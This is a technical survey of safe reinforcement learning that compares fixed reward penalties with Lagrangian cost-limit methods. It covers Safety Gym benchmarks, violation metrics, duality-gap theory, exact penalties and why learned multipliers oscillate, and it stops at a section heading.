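# Constraint violations under fixed reward penalties and under Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning

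## Cost limits, penalties and how violations are counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the outcome. An episode is a sequence of these steps from a starting point to a stopping point. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the return, which is the average total reward per episode.

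Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and some of the trials can be harmful. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot that flails at random early in training and may hit people nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must respect a safety limit while they pursue reward. It needs a second signal alongside the reward, the cost, which counts unsafe events. The two main ways to use this signal are to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, or to set a cost limit, the highest acceptable average cost per episode, and let the training procedure work out how heavily to penalize cost.

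### The two objectives

Side by side, the objectives look like this:

$$\text{Fixed penalty: } \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{Cost limit: } \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The policy π has return J_r(π) and average cost per episode J_c(π). The designer chooses the penalty weight w before training and keeps it fixed. The cost limit is d.

A reinforcement learning problem with cost limits is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent's task, consists of states, actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) credit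 this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. The policies that respect every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. That policy may have to choose actions at random in some states, because mixing a higher-cost and a lower-cost action can meet a limit exactly even if neither action alone would. A policy that exceeds a limit even slightly is excluded, even if its return is higher. Under a fixed penalty, the same policy is chosen over a feasible one whenever its extra return exceeds w times its extra cost.

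A fixed penalty requires no change to the training algorithm. The designer replaces the reward r at each step with r − wc, where c is the cost of that step, and the agent maximizes the result. A Lagrangian method also trains on a penalized reward, but it adjusts the weight during training. This weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, rises while average cost is above the limit d and falls while average cost is below it. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien note in *Position* (2025). In practice, a fixed penalty requires the designer to choose how much reward to deduct per unit of cost, whereas a Lagrangian method requires a limit on the cost itself.

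Many experiments on this subject start from one of two training algorithms. At each update, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) searches for the policy with the greatest estimated gain within a fixed distance of the current one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits changes in a similar way with less computation, by removing the incentive to move any action's probability far from its present value in a single update. Neither accounts for cost by itself, and the versions called PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a learned multiplier. A third algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), solves a small constrained problem at each update and carries no multiplier over to the next.

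### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019 in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one actuator to turn and another to drive. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each, and must first learn to walk. Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a target position, and a new target appears when it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box into a target area.

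The unsafe elements include hazards, which are circles on the ground that offer no physical resistance, so only the cost signal discourages the robot from driving through them. Vases are fragile objects, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button task, the wrong buttons are also unsafe. Level 0 of each task has none of these elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 is dense with them. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the level.

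By default, the cost is 1 for a step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, however many things the robot hits at once. Cost therefore measures time spent in unsafe conditions more than the number of accidents. For example, a robot that stays inside one hazard for 40 steps incurs a cost of 40. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25. They trained Point and Car for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for ten times as long.

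The simulator draws a new layout of targets and obstacles at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one safe path. The layouts at the end of training are new to the agent but come from the same distribution as earlier ones. Ray and colleagues did not hold out any layouts for testing.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor now in use, because mujoco-py, the software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator, lost support after 2021. They kept the three robots and the three tasks and added others, including a racing car, a four-legged "ant" and a group of tasks in which the danger is excessive speed. Researchers still publish results on Safety-Gymnasium, although its code had not changed for more than a year when Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* page copied the project's repository record.

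Costs from the two suites are not quite comparable. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical models of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) also report in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium add up the separate violation signals at each step, so a single step can cost more than 1. The customary limit is still 25, which can be somewhat harder to meet than the same limit in the 2019 suite.

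### Final cost, normalized violation and cost rate

"The agent broke the limit" can refer to the final policy or to everything the agent did during training. Ray and colleagues used a separate measure for each.

Final cost is the average cost per episode at the end of training, and it is directly comparable with d. It describes the policy a designer would deploy but does not measure how many hazards the robot crossed while learning.

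Normalized violation puts final cost on a scale that allows averages across environments:

$$\text{normalized violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

The normalized violation divides a constrained agent's excess cost over the limit by that of ordinary PPO, trained on reward alone in the same environment. If PPO stays within the limit, a tiny positive floor replaces the denominator. Suppose the limit is 25, PPO ends at a cost of 75 and a constrained agent ends at 35. Their excesses are 50 and 10, so the normalized violation is 0.2. Any agent that ends at or below the limit scores 0, so a run far under the limit in one environment cannot offset a violation in another. The score also depends on how far PPO exceeds the limit. If PPO ended at 45, the same excess of 10 would score 0.5.

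The cost rate is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps the agent has taken. A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Over ten million steps in Safety Gym, an agent that respects this limit on average can take up to 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues called their choice of cost rate "potentially controversial". They argued that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and that a rate allows at least a rough comparison between short and long runs, whereas total cost grows with run length. They preferred to count all cost, including cost below the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually represent equal amounts of risk. They ranked every agent that ends within the limit ahead of every agent that ends above it, regardless of return, and then compared the compliant agents by return and cost rate.

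Cost rate is a ratio of two totals, so it does not reflect the order or spread of the costs and cannot distinguish steady behaviour from large swings. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Three invented runs of 10,000 episodes, all with a limit of 25, show how much information this can lose. The last two columns use ways of counting violations from the theoretical literature.

| Run | Average cost per episode during training | Final cost | Cost rate | Excess, with offsets | Excess, without offsets |
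|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 throughout | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging | 0 for half the episodes, 50 for the other half, in turns | 0 or 50 | 0.025 | 0 | 125,000 |
| Bad start | 160 for the first 1,000 episodes, then 10 | 10 | 0.025 | 0 | 135,000 |

All three agents have the same cost rate. The swinging agent breaks the limit in half of its episodes, and its final cost depends on when training stops. The agent with the bad start spends a period at more than six times the limit but ends as the safest of the three.

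The same difficulty arises in proving bounds on violations. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the term "error cancellations" for sums in which an episode under the limit offsets one over it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls a sum that allows such offsets the "weak" regret, which an algorithm can keep at zero forever while alternating between violation and excessive caution. The "strong" regret counts only the positive excess and is harder to bound. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) discusses these two alongside a still stricter standard, which allows no violation in any training episode. Only the steady run in the table would meet it. Lagrangian methods are prone to swings, so a low cost rate from one of them needs to be checked against the training curve.

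### What an average limit says about one episode

These measures can miss dangerous episodes even when the policy is steady, because the limit d applies to the average cost over episodes. If nine episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 250, the average is 25. The policy then satisfies a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten reaches ten times that limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cautions in its definition of safety that an expected-cost constraint does not guarantee that a given trajectory's cost stays at or below d.

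A policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies for 100 new episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium and computed both the mean cost and the average cost of the worst ten episodes. On PointGoal1, the policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 19, under the limit of 25, but their worst ten episodes averaged 139. The other ninety must have averaged less than 6. Meeting the limit also came with a much lower return. The CPO policies earned 2.9, while the best of the other algorithms, all of which exceeded the limit, earned about 25. These figures come from three training runs.

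A learned multiplier does not, on its own, control how costs are distributed across episodes. Its update depends only on the difference between average cost and the limit d, so two policies with the same average cost produce the same adjustment even if their costs are distributed differently. The average is also only an estimate. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues updated the policy after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so a single episode with a cost of 250 raises the average by about 8, a third of the limit.

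Kushwaha and colleagues describe other kinds of limit: limits that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque for a robot's joint; limits on the probability of failure; and limits on the average of the worst cases, which Tetteh and Fleming measured. A limit on the probability of failure can be written as a limit on average total cost. If the cost is 1 on entry to a failure state that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the average cost per episode is the probability of failure, and d = 0.01 allows one failure in a hundred episodes. Safety Gym's cost can reach 1,000 in an episode, so its average is not a probability. The limit on average total cost remains the most common choice in research, and "violation" below means exceeding that limit unless otherwise stated.

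### The 2019 case for constraints

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration, and they gave two arguments against a fixed penalty.

The argument for setting a limit rather than a penalty is that no one can compute the right penalty weight from the desired limit before training. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

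An invented example shows why it is hard to choose a fixed penalty that enforces a given cost limit. A robot has three possible policies: a direct route through hazards with return 20 and cost 60, a detour with return 15 and cost 20, and standing still, with return 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 25, so the detour is the best policy allowed. With a penalty of 0.1, the direct route scores 14 and the detour 13, so the robot drives through the hazards. With a penalty of 1, they score −40 and −5, so the robot stands still. Any penalty between 0.125 and 0.75 selects the detour, but that range depends on the returns and costs of the three policies, which are unknown before training, and can't be worked out from the limit alone. If the reward is later multiplied by ten, the range becomes 1.25 to 7.5, and a penalty of 0.5, which used to select the detour, now selects the direct route even though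 the limit is still 25.

A designer can search for the right penalty coefficient, but each attempt takes a full training run. In a supervised learning example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, bisection took seven runs to find the coefficient that left a neural network with half of its parameters. With a robot that learns in the real world, each attempt would also add its own violations. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit helps accountability because outsiders can check it, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, where there is no particular level to meet.

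The argument that a fixed penalty ignores any requirement to be safe during training, even when its best policy avoids the hazards, is a weaker reason to prefer a Lagrangian method than it seems. The CMDP constrains the policy, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself provide a way to satisfy the constraint during exploration. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a learned multiplier typically starts at zero, so early in training it can penalize cost less than a sensible fixed weight would. Both kinds of agent also have to run into hazards before they can learn to avoid them. Experiments are needed to determine which kind accumulates fewer violations. The 2019 benchmark could not settle this because, although its Lagrangian agents mostly kept to the limit, it included no agent with a fixed penalty above zero.

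Ray and colleagues also discussed a criticism of their own proposal, that people can get cost functions wrong in the same ways as reward functions. An agent that respects a badly designed cost function may be unsafe even though it complies by every measure. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", where alignment means making an agent behave as its user intends. Safety Gym contains a small, deliberate example. Its level 1 Goal environments include a vase that the robot can hit at no cost, so an agent could knock it over in every episode and have a final cost of zero.

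They replied that constraints are compatible with methods that learn objectives from human judgments, since the same methods can learn a cost function. They conjectured that separate "do" and "don't" functions would be easier to learn, and that a rule against striking people would transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They gave no experimental evidence for either conjecture. The critique is sound, but it applies equally to a fixed penalty, which multiplies the same cost signal by a constant and so has the same errors.

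## When a fixed penalty and a cost limit select the same policy

For an agent that optimizes perfectly, there is an exact relation between the policies that a fixed penalty selects and those that a cost limit selects. It comes from the Lagrangian, a function that combines return and cost in one number:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For a given multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is the fixed-penalty objective with weight w = λ, plus λd, where d is the cost limit. Since λd is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect which policy scores highest.

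Two problems follow from the Lagrangian, depending on the order of the steps:

$$\text{Constrained problem: } \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) \qquad\qquad \text{Dual problem: } \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

The constrained problem is equivalent to scoring each policy by its lowest Lagrangian value over all λ ≥ 0 and choosing the policy with the highest score. A policy that exceeds the cost limit is never chosen, because increasing λ lowers its Lagrangian without bound. A policy that keeps to the limit has its lowest value at λ = 0, where the Lagrangian equals its return. The dual problem finds the highest Lagrangian value any policy can reach for each λ, then chooses the λ that makes this value lowest. Lagrangian methods work on the dual problem because, for a fixed λ, maximizing over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward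 r − λc.

The dual value is never below the constrained optimum, because the best compliant policy has J_c ≤ d and its Lagrangian is therefore at least as high as its return at every λ. The difference between the two values is called the duality gap, and in many optimization problems it is positive. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that it is zero for CMDPs.

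They assumed that reward and cost are bounded, that at least one policy keeps its cost strictly under the limit (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any stochastic policy. Their return and cost are discounted sums over infinitely many steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, for some γ below 1.

Under Slater's condition, the duality gap is zero even though return is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. The proof represents each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are halfway between theirs. The return-cost frontier therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which together with Slater's condition makes the gap zero.

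The optimal multiplier λ* solves the dual problem. It is the slope of the frontier at the cost limit, or the return an agent gains for each extra unit of permitted cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this slope to describe how restrictive a limit is. Where the frontier is steep, a slightly tighter limit greatly reduces return.

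### Two policies and a limit of 25

Suppose an agent has a fast policy with return 20 and cost 60, and a careful policy with return 10 and cost 10. The limit on average cost is 25. The agent can also mix the policies by choosing one at random at the start of each episode. The best mixture within the limit uses the fast policy in 30% of episodes, because 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and its average return is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13.

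| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 20 | 60 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Fast in 30% of episodes | 13 | 25 | 10.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Always careful | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A weight below 0.2 selects the fast policy and a weight above 0.2 selects the careful one. At exactly 0.2, both policies and every mixture of them score 8, so no fixed penalty singles out the constrained optimum. Training with a weight of 0.2 does not favor the 30% mixture over the fast policy, which is at more than twice the limit.

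Even so, the duality gap is zero. The Lagrangian of the fast policy is 20 − 35λ and that of the careful policy is 10 + 15λ. The larger of the two falls from 20 at λ = 0 to 13 at λ = 0.2, then rises. So λ* is 0.2 and the dual value is 13, the same as the return of the constrained optimum. The penalized and constrained problems therefore have the same optimal value at λ*, but a policy trained at λ* may still violate the limit.

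With perfect optimization, a penalty weight above λ* never selects a policy over the cost limit. At λ*, the constrained optimum scores at least as well as any other policy, so a policy with one more unit of cost than the optimum has at most λ* more return, and a heavier weight deducts more than that. By the same reasoning, if λ* is positive, a weight below it never selects a policy under the limit, although it can select one exactly at the limit. A weight that is too heavy can still reduce return, and in the example it loses 3 of the 13 units.

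How much return a heavy penalty wastes depends on the policies available. The robot with three routes in the previous section could take a detour with return 15 and cost 20. If it may mix routes, its constrained optimum is to take the direct route in one episode out of eight and the detour in the rest, for an average return of 15.6. A fixed penalty with any weight between 0.125 and 0.75 selects the detour every time, which lowers the return by only 0.6. The policies that a fixed penalty can select reliably are those at the corners of the frontier, where its slope changes abruptly.

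### What weighted rewards cannot express

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a small monitoring task with two constraints. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region while maximizing its time at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

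The agent now earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves half of its time for the two regions when together they need two thirds. If λ₁ is above 1 and above λ₂, the best policy stays in the first region forever. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including the right one, and the agent can't learn anything from the reward.

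Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that every solution of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but some policies that maximize it may not solve the constrained problem. Spoor and colleagues repeat the common statement that solving the penalized problem at λ* is equivalent to solving the constrained one. This is true of the optimal value, but it is true of the policy only if a single policy maximizes the Lagrangian.

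Ties, in which more than one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, are probably widespread. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but a constrained one (CMDP) often needs a policy that does. If only randomizing policies solve the constrained problem, the Lagrangian at λ* must have both a randomizing and a non-randomizing maximizer.

Their remedy is to make the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for each of many values of λ. After training, λ keeps rising and falling with the agent's cost, which switches the agent from one policy to another. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements.

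In the two-policy example, a fast episode exceeds the limit by 35 and a careful one is 15 under it. The multiplier therefore rises by 35 times its step size after a fast episode and falls by 15 times its step size after a careful one. It can hover around 0.2 only if 30% of the episodes are fast, which gives the optimal return of 13 on average, although the agent never follows the optimal policy.

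Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under assumptions close to those of the zero-gap theorem, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. The return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four.

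The guarantee depends on the multiplier continuing to change after training, so the agent must be able to measure its own cost after deployment. It covers the whole trajectory, not a policy saved at an arbitrary moment. A designer who stops the two-policy agent during a fast episode and deploys that policy gets a cost of 60 in every episode. This makes the final cost reported in benchmarks less reliable. Averaging all the policies from training would recover the optimum, but there is usually no compact way to average neural networks as policies, and storing every version is impractical.

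*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the negative result. It shows that no stationary reward can express goals that are convex functions of the time a policy spends in each state and action, a class that includes CMDPs. A stationary reward, such as a fixed penalty, depends only on the current state and action and never changes with time. The state-augmented agent avoids this restriction because its reward weights change as it acts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, makes a more practical case for constraints, arguing that real problems are usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

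### Rules that forbid a state

Suppose the careful policy has a cost of 0 instead of 10, and the limit is 0. Any penalty above 1/6 now selects the careful policy, which is also the constrained optimum. Raising the penalty to 100 leaves its return at 10, because a policy with zero cost is never penalized.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that this holds more generally for a rule never to enter a set of failure states. Avoiding the failure states themselves isn't enough, because an agent can be in a state that has not failed but from which failure is inevitable, like a robot that has already driven off a shelf and is falling. They call the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. If a constant T_f bounds the time between leaving the kernel and failing, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is both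 safe and the best of the safe policies. In discrete time, a sufficient value is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{out}-R_{in}}{\gamma} - V_{min}\right]$$

R_U is the highest reward in any state from which failure is inevitable. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that leads into it. V_min is the best return a safe agent can get from the worst starting state in the kernel. The bracket compares the most an agent could gain by heading for failure with the least it could get by staying safe. The factor in front grows with the delay because a penalty that arrives T_f steps later is discounted by a factor of γ^{T_f}. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 20 steps multiplies the required penalty by about 8, and 50 steps by about 194.

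The required penalty depends on the reward as well as the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward only for being at rest at its target position, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned a reward for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111 times the reward, because it had to outweigh what the satellite could earn while moving too fast to avoid failure.

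The zero-gap theorem does not cover a cost limit of 0, because no policy can have a cost below 0 and so Slater's condition fails. The bound on the time to failure replaces that condition. Without such a condition, there may be no penalty large enough to bring the cost to 0. For example, if an agent could earn a return of √c by accepting a cost of c, its best choice at penalty weight w would be a cost of 1/(4w²), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches 0.

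Massiani and colleagues also gave an example in which the guarantee fails because the designer permits some risk. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. With a permitted discounted risk of 0.01, the constrained optimum is to take the action with probability 0.1. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities give the same return. They concluded that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks with a non-zero limit. This is true for finding the constrained optimum, but in this example a penalty above 10 still satisfies the limit.

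Their theorem assumes that actions have deterministic effects. They expect it to extend to noisy environments if there are some states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the noise. If there are none, they recommend limiting risk instead. The standard limit of 25 in Safety Gym allows some unsafe contact, so the favourable result for forbidden states does not apply to it.

### Penalties on the excess

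A designer can also keep the weight fixed but apply it only to cost above the limit. The agent then maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

with a constant weight κ. With κ = 0.3 in the two-policy example, the fast policy scores 20 − 0.3 × 35 = 9.5, the careful one 10 and the 30% mixture 13. The mixture is now the only best policy, and any larger weight gives the same result.

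Along the frontier between the two policies, each extra unit of cost brings 0.2 more return. Below the limit the penalty is zero, so the agent gains by moving up to the limit. Above the limit, each extra unit of cost still adds 0.2 return but also adds a penalty of 0.3, so the optimum is at the limit, where the penalized objective has a kink. Such a penalty is called exact because a finite weight reproduces the solution of the constrained problem.

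*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the solutions coincide whenever κ is greater than λ*, if the objective is concave, the constraint is convex and a strictly feasible point exists. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar theorem for the small problem solved at each policy update, and allows κ to equal the largest multiplier. A larger κ is safer because equality can produce a tie. In the two-policy example, the fast policy at κ = 0.2 scores 20 − 0.2 × 35 = 13, the same as the optimum.

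A smooth penalty, such as one that subtracts (κ/2)(J_c − d)² from the return when the agent is over the limit, has no kink at the limit. Just above the limit the penalty is almost flat, while excess cost still brings return at the rate λ*. The agent therefore goes over the limit until the slope of the penalty, κ(J_c − d), reaches λ*, which leaves an excess of λ*/κ. With λ* = 0.2 and a limit of 25, a weight of 0.01 gives a cost of 45, a weight of 0.1 gives 27 and a weight of 1 gives 25.2. The violation shrinks as the weight grows but stays above zero for any finite weight.

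A learned multiplier can remove the remaining violation. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) combines one with a quadratic penalty on cost above the limit. The quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, and the multiplier supplies the missing slope. The paper proves that, with a finite weight on the quadratic penalty, the combined problem keeps the original problem's solutions, meaning the points that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for an optimum.

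Exact penalties are a weaker argument for fixed penalties than they appear, because their formula contains the limit d. They also depend on the policy's average cost over many episodes, so a designer can't subtract them from the reward at each step. The training algorithm has to estimate the average cost and switch the penalty on and off as the estimate crosses the limit.

The designer still has to choose κ without knowing λ* before training. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls the required bound intractable to estimate and reports that κ = 5 worked across its tasks. Choosing κ leaves more room for error than choosing an ordinary penalty weight, because κ only has to be larger than λ*, while an ordinary weight has to equal it and even then leaves more than one policy tied for the highest penalized return.

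Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, added the cost so far in the episode to the state, so that the policy can depend on how close the episode is to the limit. An episode that stays within the limit has no penalty, and one that exceeds it has a fixed weight times its whole cost subtracted from its reward. They proved that with a large enough finite weight, every policy that is optimal for the penalized reward meets the limit on average cost, though it may earn less reward than the best policy that meets the limit.

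In the two-policy example, the fast policy exceeds the cost limit of 25 in every episode, so a penalty weight above 1/6 selects the careful policy, which has a return of 10. The theorem requires a weight of at least 0.67, about four times what is needed here. An infinite weight rules out any episode over the limit, which is stricter than limiting the average cost.

### Exact optima and trained networks

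The theorems describe policies that maximize an objective exactly, but deep reinforcement learning searches a restricted set of policies and rarely finds the best of them.

Paternain and colleagues extended their result to networks that can approximate any policy to within an error ε. The gap is then no longer zero, but it is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. They acknowledged that commonly used networks often aren't this flexible, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. If the fast route starts to the left and the careful one to the right, such a network cannot put 30% of its probability on one and 70% on the other with nothing in between.

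Another experiment tested the theory on a grid where an agent could cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact search found the best path for each multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced the search, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Coarser policies, which treated neighbouring squares as one, had larger gaps, and the coarsest could not learn the task. The agent used the safe bridge with both methods, so an imperfect optimizer was enough to comply on this small problem.

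Massiani and colleagues said that their analysis does not hold for neural networks. A large penalty lowers the value of unsafe states without changing the value of safe ones only if the two values are independent, and a network that generalizes between similar states links them. They left open whether a finite penalty is still enough. They also warned that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration, so a penalty that is harmless in theory may leave a real agent with little return.

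Zero duality gap can also fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the agent must do well in the worst case. The gap is positive, but it is zero when the range narrows to a single value. The proof of zero gap for a known environment relies on return and cost being linear in the time a policy spends in each state and action. Worst-case return and cost aren't linear in this way, because the worst environment can differ from one policy to the next. So even if the constrained problem and its dual have equal optimal values in the training environment, they may not when the designer wants compliance across a range of environments.

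None of these results limits the number of violations during training. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues bounds the number of multiplier updates, and assumes that a reinforcement learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier before each update. They noted that running the algorithm to convergence every time may take too much computation, and that the usual alternative is to update the policy and the multiplier in parallel. The policies produced during training then need not be optimal for any multiplier, and their costs can be above or below the limit.

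## Why a learned multiplier oscillates and overshoots the limit

In deep reinforcement learning, a Lagrangian method updates the policy and the multiplier λ together, without waiting for either to converge. Early in training, cost can climb far above the limit (overshoot) before the penalty is large enough to bring it down. Later, cost can oscillate repeatedly around the limit. Both problems come mainly from the rule that updates λ.

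### One pass through PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian repeats a loop of four steps. The numbers here are from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which uses this loop as the Safety Gym baseline for its own versions.

The agent first collects experience with its current policy. Stooke and colleagues ran 104 copies of the environment for 128 steps each, or 13,312 steps per batch, and recorded the reward and cost of each step. The program then averages the total cost of the episodes that ended during the batch to get Ĵ_c, an estimate of the policy's cost per episode.

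The third step updates the policy. Two neural networks called critics predict future reward and future cost from the current state. With their help the program computes two advantages for each action the agent took: how much more reward, and how much more cost, the action brings than the policy's usual behavior in that state. PPO trains on a weighted combination of the two:

$$A(s,a) = \frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{1+\lambda}$$

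Cost has no influence on the policy at λ = 0, the same weight as reward at λ = 1, and nine tenths of the total weight at λ = 9. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing a very large change in the policy.

The last step adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I(\hat J_c - d)\bigr)$$

K_I is the step size for the multiplier λ. With a limit of 25 and K_I = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Stooke and colleagues adjust λ just before the policy update, but the order matters little because the loop repeats thousands of times.

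*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes λ as a learned penalty weight on constraint violation. λ begins to fall as soon as cost is below the limit, even if the policy is only just safe. *SGPC* (2026) explains that with a smaller multiplier, reward dominates the objective again and can pull the policy back over the limit.

### Why convergence proofs need a slow multiplier

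Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that a method of this type converges to a policy that meets its constraint. The proof requires the step sizes of both the policy and the multiplier to shrink during training. They must shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, so that neither quantity stalls before it converges, and quickly enough that the sums of their squares are finite, so that random errors average out. The multiplier's step size must also shrink faster than the policy's, so that the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's approaches zero.

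This last condition makes it valid to treat λ as a constant while the policy trains. For each value of λ, the policy converges to a local optimum of the penalized reward. The change in λ then depends only on the cost of that trained policy, so λ can be analyzed on its own. Without the condition, λ would respond to the cost of a half-trained policy, and that cost is a poor indication of whether the current penalty is heavy enough. The theorem also assumes that every local minimum of cost is a policy within the limit, because otherwise training can stop at a policy that violates the constraint.

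The condition can lead to constraint violations during training. If λ starts at zero and rises slowly, the policy has time to become good at earning reward under a penalty that is too light. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the result of training after infinitely many updates and allows any finite number of violations on the way.

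In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0 and gave it a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy network. To avoid oscillations, they also multiplied λ's step size by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update. A million updates reduce it by only 0.1%, so the step size was effectively constant and the experiments did not meet the conditions of the proof. Most deep learning implementations depart from these conditions in a similar way.

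### The multiplier as a sum of past violations

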